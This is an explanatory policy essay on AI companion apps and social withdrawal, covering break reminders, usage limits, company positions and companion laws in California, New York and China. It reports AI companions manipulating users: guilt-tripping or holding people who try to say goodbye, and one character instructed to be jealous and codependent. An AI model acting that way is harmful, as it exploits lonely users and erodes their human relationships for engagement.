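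Break reminders are the most popular remedy with legislators, and online gambling provides a large test of them. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported in 2015 on a site that showed slot-machine players a pop-up after 1,000 games in a row. About 0.7% of players stopped after a plain message, and about 1.4% stopped after a version with advice and a comparison with other players. Nearly everyone kept playing after either message. People three hours into a conversation with an AI companion may be just as determined to continue.

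Many reminders also tell users that the companion isn't human, which most users already know. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study chatbots and mental health, have warned that such reminders could distress isolated users without weakening their attachment.

A firm daily limit could do much more, because a few people account for so much of the use. In the earlier example, nine in ten daily users spent 15 minutes a day with a companion and the tenth spent five hours. A two-hour limit would not affect the nine and would cut total use by about 41%. If D, the time with people lost per hour of use, were 0.25, the heavy user would regain 45 minutes a day with people. This assumes that the user doesn't open a second app, and that each hour cut restores as much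 time with people as an hour of use took away. Someone whose friends have drifted away may spend the freed time alone.

The last remedy is for the companion to encourage contact with other people. No published trial seems to have tested whether such prompts lead anyone to make contact. The experiment in which people rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI suggests that helping users with a specific conversation is more promising than telling them in general terms to see friends.

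### What six companies have said and done

Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives dates.

| Company | Stated position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said in August 2025 that it did not aim to hold people's attention. Added a section on respecting users' real-world ties to its rules for models that October | Break prompts in long sessions (2025). Parental controls, with quiet hours and an option to turn off memory (2025) |
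| Anthropic | Its 2026 constitution for its model Claude says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | Tells Claude to support people who rely on it while caring that they have other support |
| Character.AI | Decided in October 2025 that under-18s should not have open-ended chats with its characters | Limited them to two hours a day, then ended those chats in November 2025 |
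| Replika | Founder Eugenia Kuyda argued in 2024 that companions should aim at human flourishing, not engagement | Restricts the app to adults. Has advertised a companion "always on your side" |
| Meta | States engagement as the goal of training its characters (2026) | Suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026 while it prepared parental controls |
| xAI | – | Launched companions in July 2025 with a score that rose as users flirted and unlocked more intimate content |

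OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of the six companies whose written rules for their models address displacement among adults. Outsiders can't tell from these rules what happens in practice. Replika's founder opposes optimizing for engagement, yet De Freitas and colleagues' audit found that 31% of the app's replies to goodbyes were manipulative. xAI went furthest in the other direction, telling its character Ani to be jealous and codependent, according to instructions that users extracted from its app in 2025.

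After several families sued it, Character.AI took the most drastic step, ending open-ended chats for users under 18. The cutoff also created a natural experiment, because users just under 18 can be compared with those just over it, who kept their chats. Comparing how much the two groups saw their friends would be more informative than most studies in this field, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

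### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. General assistants have wider uses, so the law probably covers them, and most people who use AI for company prefer them. The law also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, even if a player has used one for company for years.

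For adults, the law requires companies to give notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is, and to have a procedure to keep it from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how long people spend with the product. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

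An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing displacement. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement. This requirement would have applied to users of every age, but the legislature removed it before the bill passed.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much stricter than its predecessor. From July 2027, a company that admits under-18s must by default limit them to one hour a session and two hours a day, switch off notifications, and stop the companion from carrying memories from one conversation to the next. (The rules on memory are looser from age 16.)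 Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from:

- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to have feelings, or a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

These clauses cover most of the behaviours in Chen and Hiniker's catalogue. The Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) said in April that the bill would establish measures to prevent isolation, but the word "isolation" doesn't appear in the law the governor signed. The harms that the law requires companies to assess are physical, financial and severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. If a companion left a teenager without friends but content, it might cause none of these harms.

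The law has other gaps. The two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Adam's Law also repeals the earlier law's duties towards minors but sets no date for the repeal. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the state will apparently require no break reminders from January to June 2027.

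New York's law covers both adults and children but requires little. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) counts a system as an AI companion only if it remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. It also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, which may exempt some general assistants.

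*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), as published by Public.Law, requires AI companion companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours in a long one, that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice needn't suggest a break. The law also requires a procedure for addressing suicide and self-harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the penalties at up to $15,000 a day.

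### China

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services to the public that imitate a person's character and manner and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, educational tools and the like are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows how directly some of the articles address displacement:

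- Article 8 forbids pandering to users so excessively that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
- Article 10 says that replacing social interaction, controlling users psychologically and inducing dependence may not be goals of the service.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, whatever the user's age.
- Article 19 requires the service to stop when the user asks to leave, and not to hold them by continuing the conversation.

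Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives at all, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services.

Much depends on how officials interpret the wording. A company that trains its companion to raise engagement could say that replacing friends was a side effect, not its goal. Article 8 does concern effects, but interpretations differ. Just Security reads it as forbidding pandering that causes either dependence or damage to relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins the two with "and", as the Japanese translation does. On that reading, a regulator would have to show both, and damage to relationships is very hard to show for one user without knowing how their friendships would have gone otherwise.

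The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工知能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticize the measures for defining terms loosely and not making clear which companies count as providers. They want the rules to consider users' mental state when identifying vulnerable people.

The measures give officials some useful data. A provider with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment that covers users' ages and how long they use the service. The measures don't require the provider to find out whether users still see their friends.

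China's fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and the highest range applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Adam's Law allows up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation, so a violation affecting two children could match China's maximum. But Chinese regulators can also order a service to close, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

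| Law | Whom it protects | Rules on time and dependence | Does it name the loss of human contact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No |
| California SB 1119 | Minors | Default limits of one hour a session and two a day, no encouragement of emotional reliance | No |
| New York | All users | Notice every three hours that the companion isn't human | No |
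| China | All users, with extra duties for minors and the elderly | Reminder every two hours, free exit, no inducing dependence | Yes |

### Federal and European proposals

American states may not be able to keep these laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on free-speech grounds, and threatened to withhold funding from states with onerous rules, according to Nelson Mullins. In Congress, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. Like most American proposals, it would not limit adults' use beyond requiring disclosure.

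In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companions for harm and how they make money from engagement. Their answers could reveal whether any company has measured how much companions displace human contact, though the inquiry by itself imposes no duties beyond answering.

In the European Union, the AI Act already bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation. The ban could apply to a companion that exploited lonely users, but a regulator would have to prove significant harm, and a gradual loss of friends is hard to prove and to attribute to the companion. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for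 a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, and that law could cover adults as well.

### Did limits on games and phones work?

South Korea's night-time gaming ban is the best-known failure. From November 2011, it barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi and colleagues (2018) used national surveys of adolescents and found no practically meaningful fall in internet use afterwards. Children could log in with a parent's identity number or switch to mobile games, which the ban didn't cover. The government abolished the ban in January 2022. The surveys asked about internet use in general, so they could have missed a small drop in night-time gaming, but children who switched from one screen to another wouldn't have spent more time with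 other people.

In 2019 China set stricter limits for minors, allowing 90 minutes of play on ordinary days, three hours on public holidays and none at night. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy play in the segment of the industry they studied. If anything, an account was about 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week after the limits as before. A serious limitation is that the records didn't include players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall among minors.

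In 2021 China limited minors to one hour of online games a day, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Large companies enforced the limit by checking identities. Tencent, the biggest, reported that minors' share of playing time in its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. The drop is too large to dismiss, but Tencent had good reason to report one, and its figures miss children who play on a grandparent's account. In a 2022 survey by the research firm Niko Partners, almost three in ten young players still exceeded three hours a week.

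So a strict, well-enforced limit can probably reduce use of a particular company's product. None of these evaluations measured whether children spent the time this freed up with other people, which is the outcome that matters for social withdrawal.

Softer limits have mixed results. In 2023, TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could pass by entering a code. In the company's own test, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from a lawsuit, which NPR reported in 2024. A companion app with the same kind of limit could truthfully advertise a one-hour cap while barely reducing use.

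Limits work better for people who want them. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them a tool for setting their own daily limits. These users weren't paid to use the tool, but it reduced their use of social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over about three months. Another group was paid to cut down for three weeks and kept using the apps less after the payments ended, so part of their earlier use seems to have been habit, which a temporary limit can weaken.

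Adam's Law falls between these cases. A teenager can't remove the limit with a code, as they can on TikTok, but a company that mistakes the teenager for an adult won't apply it. Under *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everybody. The second option closes the loophole but also restricts adults.

### The case against limits

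Most of these laws leave adults free to talk to a companion all day. But if a company in California chooses not to check ages, adults who haven't proved their age will face the same two-hour limit as children. Rules for children can also go too far. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because it might have amounted to a ban on children's use of chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025). Supporters of the bill thought he had given in to the industry. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation raised an objection similar to Newsom's against a law on addictive social media that he signed on the same day as Adam's Law, saying it would cut young people off from essential information (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting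 chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

Laws covering adults can restrict how a company behaves or what a person may choose. A law could stop companions from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye without taking anything away from people who want a companion. Banning affectionate companions would deny people the product they want, and evidence of harm to the average adult is much too weak to justify that. Tools that let people set their own limits respect their choices and, on Allcott and colleagues' evidence, have a real effect, but they won't help someone who doesn't want to cut down. A collective trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues found for TikTok and Instagram would be a stronger argument for regulation, but nobody has shown that companion users are in one.

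Limits on AI companions may take the most comfort from the people most at risk. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man whose family didn't seem to understand him, paid $40 for a companion that said its family had treated it the same way. That story was invented, which makes it manufactured intimacy by Chen and Hiniker's standards. He said the companion helped his mental health and was worth the money. A rule against companions inventing a past would protect some users from deception, but it would deprive him of something he valued, and his family probably wouldn't understand him any better.

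China's measures encourage AI companionship for the elderly to preserve its benefits, and officials have acknowledged the value of AI in their care, as CGTN (2026) reports. A company could in principle restrict only users who are becoming dependent, but it would have to monitor everyone's emotional state to find them. An earlier draft of the Chinese rules would have required companies to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final text drops that explicit requirement and calls for a warning when a company finds signs of dependence. This protects privacy better, but it also gives companies an incentive not to check for dependence.

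Taking a companion away can do harm too. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed its users, and some described the loss as a bereavement. Others tried to recreate the character on another service. China's measures require companies to announce a closure in advance where they can, and to let users copy their chat records. Character.AI reduced teenagers' chat time over several weeks before ending their chats. Gradual reduction seems sensible, but it hasn't been properly tested. The risk of grief is also a reason to set limits early, before people have spent years with a companion.

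Heavy users, the people these limits are meant for, can evade them most easily. They can open a second app, borrow a relative's account, or run an open model on a home computer, where there is no company to regulate. Latham & Watkins think China's measures are unlikely to apply to foreign providers. But evasion takes effort, and a limit can be useful without stopping everybody. It may work best on people who drift into long sessions unintentionally and worst on people who are in love with an AI companion.

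Competition gives each company a reason to wait for the others to act first. If one makes its companion less clingy and users move to a rival, the company loses money and those users don't spend any more time with friends. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage, which may partly explain why OpenAI supported Adam's Law, as Lecher found. The argument for a common rule is weaker for the crudest tactics, which make people want to quit anyway, and strongest for flattery and constant availability, which users like. Laws that require only a notice every three hours don't stop companies from competing on flattery and availability.

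### Making human contact easier

Governments could instead make it easier for people to spend time together. In Li and colleagues' trial, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, and the students needed only an introduction. A university or an employer could make such introductions cheaply. Public clubs, later opening hours for libraries and sports halls, and shared days off would give people more reasons to go out without restricting anyone.

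Giving people more chances to meet may not be enough. In 2011, Christopher Masi and colleagues pooled trials of ways to reduce loneliness. Programmes that offered more chances to meet had almost no effect, reducing loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations. Those that helped people change their negative expectations of others reduced it by 0.60, though only a few trials had tested this. Someone who expects rejection may avoid a new club and prefer an AI companion that never rejects them. The companion might instead help them practise socialising and encourage them to meet people, if its maker accepted that they would use it less.

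Difficulty finding work often keeps the most withdrawn people isolated, and a two-hour limit on a chatbot wouldn't change that. Helping them find a first job, or return to work after a long gap, would address withdrawal whether or not AI companions cause any of it.
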